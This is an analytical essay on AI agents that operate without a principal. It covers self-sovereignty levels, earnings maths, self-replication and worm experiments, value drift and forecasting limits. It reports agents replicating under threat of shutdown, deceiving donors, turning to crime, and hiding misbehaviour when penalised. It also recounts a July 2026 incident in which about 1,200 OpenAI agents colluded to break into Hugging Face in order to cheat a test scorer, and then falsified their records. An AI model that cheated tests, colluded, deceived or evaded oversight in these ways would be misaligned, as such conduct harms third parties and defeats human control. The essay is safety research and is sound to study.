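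Hu and Rong's two papers contradict each other on whether the developers of Spore.fun could switch its agents off. *Sovereign Agents* presents Spore.fun as close to maximally sovereign and claims that even its developers cannot terminate an agent once it is deployed. *Spore in the Wild*, the earlier paper, mentions a "killswitch" with which the developers could terminate any agent at will. It deserves more weight here because only it is based on interviews with the people who built the system. If it is right, the agents still had a principal in their developers, who mostly chose not to interfere.

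### Four properties and four levels

Qu and colleagues define a self-sovereign agent by four properties. It works without real-time human oversight, and it gets and spends enough resources to keep itself running without a fixed sponsor. It can move or copy itself so that no one party can easily shut it down, and it can change its methods when conditions change. They divide the path to all four properties into levels.

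| Level | What the agent can do | What would stop it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Tool-assisted | Carry out long tasks with accounts, computing and money from a sponsor | Ending the process or cancelling its passwords |
| 2. Economically self-sustained | Hold its own money and earn at least what it costs to run | Closing the one host or account it runs on |
| 3. Replication-persistent | Set up copies of itself on other machines | Removing copies faster than it makes them |
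| 4. Fully self-sovereign | Revise its own tools, code and strategies, and test the changes | Nothing that any single party can do alone |

Truth Terminal stayed at level 1. The Spore.fun agents are harder to classify because they covered their own costs and produced offspring, but all depended on the same computing network, social media site and kind of coin. Qu and colleagues consider most agents of this type fragile because they have only one way of making money.

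The levels are better read as a measure of how hard an agent would be to stop if its principal disappeared, because none of the four properties concerns authority. An agent could have all four and still be a delegated agent, for example if its developer kept a password that stops every copy. The travel agent was at level 1 on the day its firm closed, so its independence could not last.

Level 4 is the furthest off. Qu and colleagues point out that agents which rewrite their own instructions or memory often get worse at things they could do before, and that small mistakes build up over long tasks. The thresholds for levels 2 and 3 are simple enough to state as formulas.

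### The break-even condition

An agent reaches level 2 when its expected revenue over some period, such as a week, at least covers its operating costs. Qu and colleagues write this as

E[R] ≥ C_inf + C_tool + C_cloud + C_tx + C_retry

where the costs are for running the model, using outside tools, renting servers and storage, paying transaction fees, and redoing work that failed.

Suppose an agent takes on five freelance jobs a day. Clients pay $30 for each job done well and nothing otherwise. Each attempt costs the agent $6 in model and tool use, and its server costs $15 a day, so it spends 5 × $6 + $15 = $45 a day. It would earn 5 × $30 = $150 a day if every job succeeded, so it breaks even at a success rate of 45/150, or 30%.

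The Remote Labor Index gives a rough idea of how often real agents can complete paid work successfully. For the index, Mazeika and colleagues gave AI agents real freelance projects, in fields such as 3D animation, game development and architecture, and counted how often the result was at least as good as a human professional's. When they introduced the index in October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. At that rate, the agent in the example would earn $3.75 a day and lose about $41. In a November 2026 announcement, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, Anthropic reported a score of 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2. At that rate, the agent would earn about $62 a day and make a profit of about $17. The announcement also lists scores of about 21% for Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, at which the agent would still lose about $13.50 a day.

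However, the index measures the quality of finished work, and an agent can do good work and still lose money. The test supplies the projects, so an agent doesn't have to find clients as a freelancer would. If the agent in the example found only two jobs a day, it would lose about $2 a day even at 41.3%, because the server costs the same whether it is busy or idle. Other agents could also offer the same work for less, and if the price of a job fell to $20, the agent would lose almost $4 a day. The index also doesn't require an agent to pass an identity check, open an account to receive payment or win a dispute with a client. Qu and colleagues criticise existing benchmarks in general for rarely counting costs alongside revenue.

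Claude Fable 5.2 is also a closed model, so Anthropic could refuse to serve an agent that has no principal. The agent would then have to use an open-weight model instead.

An agent that makes money on average can still run out of money. With a 41.3% success rate, the agent in the example would complete none of its five jobs on about 7% of days and would lose money on nearly a third of days. It would need savings to get through a bad week, and it couldn't borrow from family as a human freelancer might.

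Qu and colleagues reply that an agent could specialise in one narrow kind of profitable work, or operate only when business is good. They also expect costs to keep falling, and cite one developer's claim that its model can run an agent for about a dollar an hour. These are fair points about whether an agent could support itself, but they don't show that any agent does.

### Agents that have tried to pay their way

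The agents that have publicly tried to pay their own running costs have mostly relied on sympathy or curiosity. In September 2026 people began receiving emails from agents asking for money. *AI Has Learned to Panhandle* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that some said they would be shut down unless they received $20, and that some pretended to be children. Henry Shevlin, a philosopher at Google DeepMind, heard from an agent that described itself as "about 12 days old" and was seeking freelance work to pay for its use of a language model. Conor Bronsdon, who writes a newsletter about AI, contacted the agent and bought an essay from it (*I Paid an AI Agent $8 to Write About its 'Life'*, Bronsdon, 2026).

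Such agents run on iLands, a site where people set them up to operate on their own and accept commissions. The company hosting them could presumably turn them off. Eight dollars would pay for about half a day of the server in the example above. Much of the appeal is novelty, so the thousandth essay by an agent about its life would probably sell for less than the first.

A more businesslike attempt is Running Unattended, a company that an AI system operates in public, with $100 and 60 days to reach $10,000 in revenue. A human opened the accounts, including those an AI cannot legally open, and supplied a prepaid card. By the end of the second day, the business had had 24 visitors and no revenue. Two days is far too short to judge it, but another AI-run business mentioned in its log still reported no revenue after about 200 days.

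Qu and colleagues cite a LinkedIn post by Luis Benavides, who wrote that his agent had published more than 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week. That is the most encouraging figure for an agent meant to fund itself. At a dollar an hour, running continuously for a week would cost $168, which would leave $32 if the income lasted and his agent cost that little to run.

Qu and colleagues acknowledged in April 2026 that no fully self-sovereign agent existed, and none of the cases reported through September qualifies as one. Agents have asked for money, received gifts and sold a few things. One, the original Spore.fun agent, stayed solvent for months on speculators' money while its developers kept a way to switch it off. No one has documented an agent without a principal that supports itself by ordinary work over a long period. A successful one might have good reason to stay hidden,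 so the lack of a public example is weaker evidence that none exists than it would be for most technologies.

### The race between copying and takedown

A level 2 agent stops if the company hosting it closes its account, even if its wallet is full. At level 3, copies hosted elsewhere keep running. Qu and colleagues state the threshold as λ_spawn > λ_takedown, meaning the agent makes new working copies faster than others remove them.

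Mathematicians call this kind of contest between copying and takedown a birth-death process. Suppose that each copy produces new copies at a constant rate of 0.5 a day and is taken down at a constant rate of 0.4 a day, with all of these events random and independent. The expected number of copies then grows at a rate of 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.1 per copy per day. After 30 days it has multiplied by e^(0.1 × 30) = e³, or about 20.

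It would be wrong to conclude that such an agent is bound to spread. Consider a line that starts from a single copy, and let q be the probability that the line eventually dies out. The first thing to happen to that copy is either a takedown, with probability 0.4/0.9 = 4/9, or a duplication, with probability 5/9. A takedown ends the line. After a duplication there are two copies, and both of their lines have to die out, which has probability q². Therefore

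q = 4/9 + (5/9)q²

This equation has two solutions, 1 and 0.8, and when copying is faster than takedown the smaller one is correct. The line therefore has an 80% chance of dying out, even though the agent satisfies the condition for level 3. Most lines that die out do so early, when one or two takedowns are enough to end them. By day 30, about 79% of lines would be gone and the survivors would average about 96 copies each, so the average across all lines would be twenty.

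Defenders therefore gain most from acting early, and they also have to stop every line. If such an agent were released ten times, the probability that all ten lines died out would be 0.8¹⁰, or about 0.11. But when takedowns are at least as fast as copying, every line eventually dies out, however many there are.

The model leaves out, among other things, that real takedowns are not independent. A cloud company that learns to recognise one copy can delete all the copies it hosts at about the same time, and a shared weakness may eliminate ten lines at once. This helps the defenders, but it also means copies spread over several companies and countries are safer than the same number in one place.

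Copying also costs money. The agent in the freelance example clears about $17 a day, so it could pay for half a new copy a day only if each copy cost less than about $34 to set up. Each copy would also need five jobs a day, so 96 copies would need 480 and would compete with each other to get them. An agent that buys its computing honestly may run out of customers long before anyone tracks it down.

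### What replication experiments have found

An agent that steals computing power has no such limit. Two experiments in 2026 tested whether current models can break into other computers and set up working copies of themselves there.

Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, tested whether models could hack into deliberately vulnerable test servers and copy themselves onto them. The four open-weight models they tested succeeded in between 0% and 33% of runs. Closed models cannot copy themselves because they have no access to their own weights, so the researchers had them install one of the open-weight models. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, did so in 81% of runs, compared with 6% for Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025. In one demonstration, a single instruction started a chain of copies that reached three more machines across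 three countries in under three hours, after which the researchers stopped it.

The servers in these tests were easy targets with no defences, and the researchers told the models to do it. The success rates exclude runs in which a model refused. The largest open-weight model refused in 77 of 124 runs, and counting those as failures lowers its success rate from 19% to about 7%. But refusals are a weak barrier for open-weight models, because anyone with the weights can try to train the refusals away.

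*AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) describes a worm, a program that spreads from computer to computer, built around an open-weight model small enough to run on one graphics processor. The researchers released it 15 times on an isolated network of 33 machines, for a week each time. It copied itself to 62% of the machines on average, and in some runs the copies reached a seventh generation. The researchers had given the machines common security weaknesses and left out features that would have made the worm harder to detect. The worm would presumably have infected fewer machines on a well-defended network.

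Because the worm ran its model on the machines it had taken over, each new infection cost its makers nothing. An agent that steals computing power this way can skip level 2 and go straight to level 3. But owners have strong reason to remove a worm from their machines, while a cloud company has little reason to evict a customer who pays on time, so theft raises the takedown rate as well as the copying rate. The worm's success against prepared targets is weak evidence of how quickly defenders on the open internet would respond.

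Both experiments measured models' ability to copy themselves, which Air and colleagues distinguish from their tendency to do so without being told to. Air and colleagues cite some evidence of that tendency from an earlier study by Zhang and colleagues, in which more than half of the models tested attempted to replicate when they were under operational pressure and had access to suitable machines. The Shanghai AI Laboratory has since added a test of replication under repeated threats of termination, which *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes as a check for behaviour driven by survival.

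Two leading AI companies have given replication less weight in their safety policies. Air and colleagues report that Anthropic once treated replication as a trigger for stronger safeguards, downgraded it to a checkpoint in 2024, and dropped it from the relevant thresholds in 2026. OpenAI moved it to a research category, where it no longer delays a model's release.

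## Why independent agents are hard to predict

The replication experiments measured what models can do when researchers instruct them. An agent with no principal would get no such instructions, and its behaviour months after release is hard to foresee for three reasons. Whatever keeps the agent funded may gradually change its behaviour, with nobody to correct it. It might earn money through honest work or crime. It would also deal with many other agents, and groups of agents can do things no member would do alone.

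Delegated agents share some of this unpredictability. Groups of them are as hard to predict as groups of independent agents. They can also drift, but a principal can notice the change and reverse it. Whether they will turn to crime is easier to predict, because a principal usually pays their bills and is held responsible for any fraud they commit.

### How behaviour could drift

The argument that an independent agent will drift runs as follows:

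1. Its behaviour varies, either over time or between copies.
2. Some variations bring in more money than others.
3. Agents with more money run for longer and can pay for more copies.
4. Nobody with authority reverses a change that is profitable but harmful.
5. Harmful behaviour is sometimes the most profitable kind.

So, given enough time, harmful behaviour becomes more common among the agents that are still running.

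Suppose the film archive's account runs low and the agent starts emailing visitors to ask for donations. It keeps notes on which emails worked. Emails that falsely claim a rare film will disappear on Friday raise three times as much as truthful ones, so the agent includes more of them in the next batch. The notes are enough to cause this shift, without any change to the model's weights. A collector who still had authority over the agent would see one of these emails and stop it from sending more.

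A population of agents can drift without any agent changing. If a thousand archives start with slightly different habits and only those that exaggerate cover their costs, a year later most of the survivors will be exaggerators. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, stress that this selection involves no intention to reproduce. Systems whose behaviour leads to more copies become more common.

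It is hard to dispute that an agent stops if it can't cover its costs, or that an agent without a principal has nobody with authority to correct it, although platforms and the police can still act from outside. The argument also depends on how much an agent's behaviour varies and how often harmful behaviour earns more, and both are uncertain.

A fixed goal doesn't necessarily make an agent predictable. Qu and colleagues limit their analysis to agents that pursue goals set by their developers and don't rewrite them, and they call the behaviour of agents that do rewrite their goals an open research problem. But their examples of fixed goals are long-term survival and sustained revenue, and an agent can pursue either by almost any method. The archive's goal stayed the same while its emails got worse. A goal that ruled out deceiving donors would constrain the agent more, provided the model kept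 applying the rule when honest emails no longer raised enough to cover its costs.

*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) objects to the comparison with evolution. Natural selection produces selfish organisms because each one depends on its own survival and offspring, whereas people select AI systems for being useful. On this view, AI systems tend to become submissive and flattering, with no desire to dominate anyone. This is a good description of a chatbot whose developer trains it to please users. It fits a self-sovereign agent less well, because that agent's survival and copies depend on its own earnings. Having to please paying customers might keep the agent useful, but people can be pleased with a result they are mistaken about, as the archive's donors were when they thought they had saved a film.

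### Whether dependence or training would prevent it

Lo and Zhao, economists at MIT, ask when selection would favour AI systems that help people. In their model, an aligned copy of a system uses some of its resources to help humans, while a self-directed copy uses all of its resources to copy itself. Helping leaves fewer resources for copying, but selection can still favour it because it works like insurance. Copies of the same system share weights and infrastructure, so they can all fail together, and humans may then choose to restore the ones that helped them.

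Here is a simple example with invented numbers. In a normal month, each aligned copy leaves 1.5 copies and each self-directed copy leaves 2. In one month out of five a shared failure knocks out every copy, and humans restore only the aligned ones. If a fraction f of the copies in a family are aligned, the family's long-run growth rate per month is

0.8 ln(2 − 0.5f) + 0.2 ln f

which is highest at f = 0.8. A family with no aligned copies grows fastest until the first failure ends it, so selection favours a family in which four copies out of five help people.

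Now suppose that half of the self-directed copies can recover from a failure without human help, perhaps because they keep backups with another cloud company. The second term becomes 0.2 ln(f + 0.5(1 − f)), and the best value of f falls to zero. The result is the same if humans restore half of the self-directed copies by mistake. Lo and Zhao prove more generally that alignment disappears when systems can restore themselves well enough, or when people are too bad at telling which systems have helped them. Keeping copies at several hosts makes an agent hard to shut down and also means that it no longer needs anyone to restore it.

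They also find that alignment established under human control can erode once that control ends and nothing else keeps rewarding it, which is the situation a feral agent is in.

*Interactive Alignment* (Chassang, 2026) comes closer to an experiment, with a small simulated economy in which language models run farms. Some farmers grow barley and others hops, and they have to trade to make beer. Each farmer follows a short written constitution, which might require it to give humans at least half its beer. It uses the beer it keeps to acquire more farms, and it revises its constitution between rounds. Humans write the first constitutions but have no control afterwards.

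Farmers that simply shared their beer soon lost out to selfish ones. A farmer that gives away half its beer has half as much to invest, so it acquires new farms at half the rate. If a tenth of all farms change hands each round, and 1% of farmers start out keeping all their beer, the selfish farmers own half the farms after about 55 rounds.

Refusing to trade with selfish farmers helped for a while. The strictest version, in which farmers trade only with equally strict farmers, lasted longer than milder versions but then collapsed more steeply, because strict farmers have few trading partners once they are a minority. Sharing lasted longest among farmers that shared and refused trade only while they formed a large enough majority. Even this depended on the strong assumption that every farmer could read its partner's constitution before trading.

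Both models may overstate the danger from an agent that sells honest work. In Chassang's game, the farmer earns nothing by sending beer to humans, whereas a freelance agent is paid for helping them. An agent's income conflicts with people's welfare mainly when customers can't judge what they are buying, or when the harm falls on someone else.

Developers hope that careful training will make a model behave well in situations they never tested, but the evidence is mixed. Lo and Zhao cite a 2025 experiment by Baker and colleagues, who penalised models for misbehaviour that was visible in their written reasoning. Under strong pressure, the models kept misbehaving but hid it. *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence* (2026) describes simulated populations of models that survive by passing alignment tests. Most of the strategies it simulated ended with deceptive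 models that scored highly but were worth little. No single remedy was enough, but combining better evaluators with tests that kept changing did work. An independent agent has only customer reviews, so there is no evaluator to improve.

Qu and colleagues conclude that alignment reduces the risk of drift without removing it. Dean Ball writes in *on the loose* that nobody can impose good training on every AI company. None of these studies followed an agent that had to pay its own running costs for months, so it is unknown how long the effects of good training would last in such an agent.

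### Work or crime

Qu and colleagues think an agent trying to maximise its revenue may discover that illegal business pays much better than legal business, even if its designer didn't intend it to break the law. People already use language models to produce spam and phishing emails. Ordinary malware mostly does what its author built it to do, but an agent could improve a fraud by trial and error. It could also pay people to do the physical parts of a crime. Agents can already hire humans through a site called RentaHuman, and Qu and colleagues imagine an agent that recruits couriers to distribute drugs.

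Ball reaches a similar conclusion by thinking about wages. He expects some agents to look for work on freelance sites such as Upwork, where they would bid against each other until the pay barely covered their running costs. They would then look for higher margins, which crime sometimes offers. He suggests that, besides stealing and hacking, agents could search public data for evidence of affairs and other secrets that people would pay to keep hidden.

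Whether enforcement deters an agent from fraud depends partly on how much the agent can earn honestly. At a 41.3% success rate, the freelance agent from the break-even example clears about $17 a day when a job pays $30 and almost nothing when a job pays $22, which is the subsistence wage that Ball has in mind. Suppose that a fraud would bring in $60 a day after costs, but that each day there is a probability p that somebody catches the agent and seizes its savings of $1,000. The fraud is then worth 60 − 1,000p dollars a day on average. If p is 5%, that comes to $10, so the agent would make more from honest work at $30 a job but more from fraud at $22.

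Three sets of facts would go a long way towards settling the question:

- **Wages.** How far does the price of a job fall once agents compete for it, and how many jobs are left at that price? Qu and colleagues expect agents to push down pay for freelance programmers in particular, which would also reduce the agents' own lawful income.
- **Enforcement.** How often do investigators catch a fraud run by an agent, and how much of the money do they recover? The main penalty for an agent is losing its money and computers, but if the money is in a cryptocurrency wallet, the authorities would have to intercept it where the agent spends it.
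- **Access.** Which job sites, cloud companies and payment services will deal with an agent that has no principal? An identity check can keep an agent off a freelance site, but a phishing email needs no one's approval. Checks that block only lawful work make crime comparatively more attractive.

Neither Ball nor Qu and colleagues give figures for any of these. Ball says he is highly uncertain how much crime to expect, partly because that depends on laws and institutions. The forecast is harder than an ordinary economic one because it depends on decisions that governments haven't made yet.

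The calculation also treats every agent as willing to commit fraud if it pays. Some models would refuse, but a few that don't could be enough to change the overall mix. In a population of 1,000 independent agents, 950 might work honestly and earn just enough to keep going, while the other 50 commit fraud and spend the profits on new copies, increasing their number by 2% a day. After 150 days there would be about 975 fraudulent agents and still 950 honest ones, although no agent had changed its behaviour. If the police removed fraudulent agents at 2% a day, their number would stay at 50, so a survey of the agents on the first day would not show which outcome to expect.

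### What 1,200 agents did in July 2026

The best evidence on groups of agents comes from the break-in at Hugging Face. Two employees of METR, which evaluates AI models, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, went to OpenAI to study how its agents had behaved. They published their findings in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

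In early July, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on a test called ExploitGym. Each agent had to break into a piece of software through one specified flaw and retrieve a hidden string of characters as proof. ExploitGym's makers estimate that about 30% to 40% of the tasks are impossible by the intended route, and agents stuck on these began looking for ways to cheat. OpenAI intended the agents to work in isolation, but on the night of 8 July one of the stuck agents left a request for help where others could find it. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By 13 July about 1,200 agents had sent each other more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had taken part in the attack on Hugging Face.

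The agents apparently wanted to learn how the test's scoring program worked. They had already found a way to work out the correct answers, but they believed the scorer would read the record of their work and reject any answer obtained in the wrong way. Hugging Face might hold data from other runs of the test, which could contain clues about how to fool the scorer.

The agents were wrong about the scorer. As METR understands it, OpenAI had not set up any such check, and the agents could have got a perfect score by submitting the answers they had. To predict the attack, someone would have had to predict that hundreds of agents would make this same mistake.

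The agents also organised themselves. One took over the notes of the agent that had started the message board and sent out hundreds of assignments. The agents that received them often passed on parts of the work. Nine of 30 agents that the investigators picked at random had received work that originated with this coordinator. Some agents looked for others that were nearly out of budget and pressed them to run experiments that would probably ruin those agents' chances at the test but produce information for the rest. Several agreed, and some of them crashed as a result.

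On the morning of 11 July, only about a fifth of the agents on the board were involved in the attack. Then one agent showed that it could read private files on a Hugging Face server. Within hours, participation rose above 90%. The investigators found that agents recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task, but joined anyway because they expected it to help with the cheating and were generally inclined to help their peers.

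Fortunato (2026) argues in *Nobody Will Pull The Trigger When Humanity Loses Control Of AI* that each step towards the message board was individually rational and that no single model explains the collective result. The sociologist Mark Granovetter showed in 1978 how this can happen in a crowd. In his example of 100 people, one will riot unprompted, another will join once one person is rioting, a third once two are, and so on up to 99. All 100 end up rioting. But if the person who needed one companion instead needs two, only one person riots. The two crowds are almost identical, so interviewing every member would hardly distinguish them.

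Imitation may only partly explain what happened in July, since the agents had also just seen evidence that the attack worked. But the example shows why testing agents one at a time can miss what they will do together. *When AIs Become Unruly Swarms* (Bariach and Law, 2026) argues more generally that AI safety will depend on the environment that agents share as well as on each model.

The incident also offers some evidence about how well training generalises. About 95% of the agents were copies of a research model that OpenAI never meant to release, but about 5% were GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model running without its usual filters against hacking. Sol's training alone was evidently not enough to keep those copies out of the attack. One researcher told the investigators that OpenAI had trained agents to collaborate in certain cases. If that explains their loyalty to the message board, a useful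 habit from training carried over to a situation where it did harm. The investigators did not test this explanation.

Chassang notes that official accounts of the attack don't mention agents copying themselves. He suggests that ideas spread instead, as successful agents persuaded others to adopt their methods. This affects how fast a group can drift, because an idea can spread through it in an afternoon, while selection among agents that go bankrupt or multiply might take months.

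### The limits of the investigation

The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had about 1,300 records of individual agents, most of them extremely long. They couldn't read them all, so they used GPT-5.6 Sol for most of the analysis. It made errors that they caught only later, and it tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was studying. Copies of the same model had taken part in the attack, so the investigators also couldn't rule out that it had misled them. About 7% of the records contained entries that agents had falsified, although all the examples the investigators found were small, obvious tests.

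OpenAI chose the dates the investigation covered and could remove confidential information from the report. METR says the report mentions any removal that was important to its conclusions. The investigation did not cover earlier message boards, which agents had been using in training since May, or the agents' later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems. It also did not establish how training had produced the behaviour or whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances. The main facts still seem secure because the messages survive. The investigators traced a random sample back to their senders and estimated that they had a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. The account of why the agents acted as they did is less certain.

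Ajeya Cotra, one of the two METR investigators, later listed her initial mistakes about the incident. She had thought that a few agents had broken out separately, that they attacked Hugging Face to steal answers, and that reports of agents leaving each other notes might be garbled. She didn't expect agents to sacrifice their own results for the group, or to go to such lengths to falsify their records. Cotra studies AI risk for a living and had read OpenAI's first public statement about the incident. Since she misjudged it so badly even after it had happened, it is hard to believe that anyone could have forecast it in June.

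OpenAI owned these agents throughout and ran them on its own computers, and none had to earn anything. The incident is therefore evidence about how agents behave in groups, not about how they behave without a principal. Baronchelli (2026), in *Who governs the swarm?*, calls them "one population with one owner" and is more concerned about a future in which agents belonging to different people routinely deal with each other.

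Ownership affected how the attack ended. Early on 12 July, a large share of the agents, including all the main coordinators, stopped running at the same moment. The investigators don't know why, but suspect that something outside the agents shut them down. Activity fell sharply, and the next day Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents. Ball expects future groups to combine models from several developers and run on dozens of cloud services. Many companies would have to cooperate to stop such a group, and any independent agents in it would have no owner to contact.

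### Moltbook

Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that became popular at the start of 2026, is a weaker case but involves far more agents. Most of its users ran OpenClaw, a program that gives an agent access to everything on its owner's computer. The agents posted about religion, security flaws, cryptocurrency schemes and what it was like to switch underlying models.

In *Into the mist*, an essay for his newsletter Import AI, Jack Clark of the AI company Anthropic compared Moltbook to a "wright brothers demo", an early proof that something can be done. Earlier demonstrations had involved tens or perhaps hundreds of agents, whereas Moltbook had tens of thousands in a messy, public setting. Clark was interested in the site as a shared notepad, where agents can leave text that influences later arrivals and large numbers of them could coordinate. This part of his essay has held up well,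 since the message board at OpenAI served both purposes five months later.

It is much less clear that Moltbook showed agents acting by themselves. *The Moltbook Illusion* (2026) points out that earlier studies of the site did not separate the agents' own behaviour from that of the people running them. An agent's post about its consciousness might have come from the model or from an owner who knew that such posts attract attention.

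The paper's method relies partly on timing. An agent left alone tends to post at regular intervals, while people intervene at irregular times. The method measures this with the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of the gaps between posts divided by their average. Gaps of 30, 31, 29 and 30 minutes give a value close to zero, while gaps of 2, 5, 240, 3 and 90 minutes give about 1.4. The paper treats values above 1.0 as a sign of human intervention.

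The timing of posts can reveal human involvement more easily than it can rule it out. An owner could tell an agent what to write about and then let it post on a regular schedule. An irregular pattern isn't conclusive either, because a computer that sleeps whenever its owner closes the lid would also produce one. The researchers therefore combine timing with other signals. Until researchers can determine how much of a post came from its owner, the more startling conversations on Moltbook are poor evidence of what agents would say to each other on their own.

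In any case, the owners could have stopped their agents by closing their laptops. In his essay, Clark describes future agents that could not be stopped this way. He expects that once open-weight models are good enough to run such agents, companies will no longer be able to use their platforms to control them, and the agents will spread as far as the available computing power allows.

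## The horizon beyond which outcomes cannot be foreseen

Drift, crime and group behaviour make independent agents hard to predict. Some writers on AI go further and claim that past a certain point nobody will be able to foresee anything useful. They often compare that point to the event horizon of a black hole. The comparison is older than AI agents, and people have used it to mean quite different things.

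### Where the idea comes from

In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that could far surpass every intellectual activity of any person. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. Good called this an "intelligence explosion". He was arguing about how fast machines might improve and did not address whether anyone could forecast the result.

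Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, added the limit on forecasting. In January 1983 he wrote in the magazine Omni that people would soon create intelligences greater than their own, and that history would then reach a point "as impenetrable as the knotted space-time" inside a black hole. SF Dictionary's *Singularity* records the phrase in its history of the word. Vinge was writing partly as a novelist who could no longer extrapolate realistically to an interstellar future.

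Ten years later, Vinge's *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993) gave the idea its best-known form. Vinge argued that once minds greater than human ones drive progress, "our models must be discarded". He wrote that science-fiction writers had perhaps been the first to feel "an opaque wall across the future". According to a collection of old predictions at Elon University, he told Wired in 1995 that everything past that point is completely unknowable.

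The event horizon and the singularity are different parts of a black hole. The Long Now Foundation, which credits Vinge with applying the metaphor to human events, explains that light and everything else vanish from our universe at the event horizon. The singularity is the anomaly at the centre, where, in Stephen Hawking's words, the laws of science and the ability to predict the future would break down. Nothing that crosses the horizon can come back, but a traveller falling into a large enough black hole would notice nothing special when crossing it.

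In June 2025, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, wrote in *The Gentle Singularity*, "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started." Kahn (2025), in *Past the event horizon?*, took this to mean that AI had begun to improve itself, and reported a heated debate about it on social media. Unlike Vinge, who used the black hole to say that nobody can see ahead, Altman used it to say that there is no going back. He wrote in the same essay that most of the path ahead "is now lit", and he made forecasts for the next two years.

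Other writers have come closer to applying the idea to independent agents. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 455*, expects AI systems to take over AI research and writes that this would lead into a "nearly-impossible-to-forecast future". One consequence he raises is companies run entirely by AI systems. Dean Ball comes closest, although he doesn't mention black holes. In *Hyperdimensional*, he compares the arrival of independent agents to the introduction of a new species into an ecosystem. He thinks there could be comparatively few of them, because independence isn't advantageous, or an unimaginably large number.

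### Three claims that run together

People who call the future of AI unforeseeable may be making any of three claims:

- Forecasts get worse the further ahead they look.
- Beyond some date, a forecast carries no information.
- Nobody can predict the moves of a mind more capable than their own.

Forecasts of almost everything get worse the further ahead they reach, but they can get worse for years and still be useful. Clark lists METR's estimates of the longest tasks that AI models can complete half the time, measured by how long they would take a skilled person. The figure was about 30 seconds in 2022, 4 minutes in 2023 and 40 minutes in 2024. Someone who assumed in 2024 that it would keep multiplying by about nine each year would have forecast six hours for 2025, which is what METR found. That was a useful forecast about a fast-moving technology, although the trend could have ended and is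 little help in predicting what agents will do with the ability.

The claim that forecasts eventually carry no information is much stronger, and chaos theory gives it an exact form.

### How quickly an error grows

A system is chaotic if tiny differences in its starting state grow exponentially. The usual example is the weather. Let δ be the error in today's measurements and λ the rate at which the error grows, so that after t days the error is δe^(λt). If Δ is the largest error that still leaves the forecast useful, the forecast fails when δe^(λt) reaches Δ. Solving for t gives the forecast horizon:

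T = (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ)

Suppose the error doubles every two days. Then λ is ln(2)/2, or about 0.35 a day. If today's measurements are off by 1% and the forecast becomes useless at an error of 100%, the horizon is ln(100)/0.35, or about 13 days. Reducing the initial error to 0.1% adds ln(10)/0.35, or less than 7 days. Every further tenfold improvement adds the same amount. A 40-day forecast would need measurements accurate to about one part in a million.

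The horizon for weather forecasts moves forward with time, since tomorrow's measurements will allow a forecast one day further ahead than today's. But Vinge's wall is fixed at an event, the arrival of superhuman intelligence, so people get closer to it as time passes.

The forecast horizon is the date after which information about current conditions no longer improves on a guess based on past records. In January nobody can say whether it will rain in Lisbon on 14 March, but centuries of weather records make it safe to say that March will be wetter than July. Independent agents have no long record of behavior, so even this kind of guess about them is poor. This is a better reason to doubt long-range forecasts about them than any resemblance to the weather.

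Outcomes are easier to foresee when someone corrects errors as they arise. Nobody can forecast the outdoor temperature at noon three weeks from now, but it is easy to forecast the temperature of a room with a working thermostat. A principal can do something similar for an agent. The travel firm didn't need to predict every odd booking its agent might attempt, because it could cancel the bad ones and change the instructions. In Clark's example, a method for making AI systems behave well is 99.9% accurate each time one system builds the next. If errors accumulate and nobody fixes any of them, its accuracy falls to about 95% after 50 generations and about 61% after 500. Assuming no correction is too pessimistic for a company that checks each new model, but more reasonable for an agent that modifies its own copies with no one watching.

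### Forecasting the number of agents

Suppose 1,000 independent agents are running today, and their net growth is known only to be between −5% and +5% a day. The lowest and highest forecasts of their number soon become very far apart.

| Days from now | Agents if the number falls 5% a day | Agents if it grows 5% a day | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 488 | 1,980 | 4 |
| 30 | 215 | 4,322 | 20 |
| 100 | 6 | 131,501 | about 22,000 |

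After 100 days, the forecast ranges from near-extinction to a population the size of a city, so a government could not use it to decide how many investigators to hire.

Unlike in the weather example, the starting number here is exact and the uncertainty is in the growth rate, so better measurement helps far more. The two extreme growth rates are about 0.1 a day apart, so after t days their forecasts differ by a factor of about e^(0.1t). If researchers could narrow the range to between −0.5% and +0.5% a day, the forecasts would take 300 days instead of 30 to differ 20-fold. This tenfold improvement in measurement would make the horizon ten times as long, whereas the same improvement in measuring the weather gains less than a week.

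However, researchers can measure only the current rate at which the number of agents is growing or shrinking. A modest change in how fast agents copy themselves, or in how fast others take them down, can turn growth into decline. A new open-weight model, a fall in the price of computing or a decision by three cloud companies could change the rate suddenly.

The upper forecast also can't continue forever. If there were only enough affordable computing for 20,000 agents, growth of 5% a day would reach that limit after about 61 days. The highest and lowest forecasts for day 100 would then differ about 3,400-fold instead of 22,000-fold. That range is still very wide, but it has a known maximum that people can use to plan for the worst.

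### Predicting a chess master

In *Belief in Intelligence* (2008), Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of advanced AI, uses a chess game against Garry Kasparov to explain what people can and can't predict about a mind more capable than their own. An ordinary player can't predict Kasparov's moves. If she could, she would play as well as he does by making whichever move she expected from him. Yet she can confidently predict that he will win. Yudkowsky calls this "Vingean uncertainty", in which greater intelligence makes an agent's actions harder to predict and their outcome easier to foresee.

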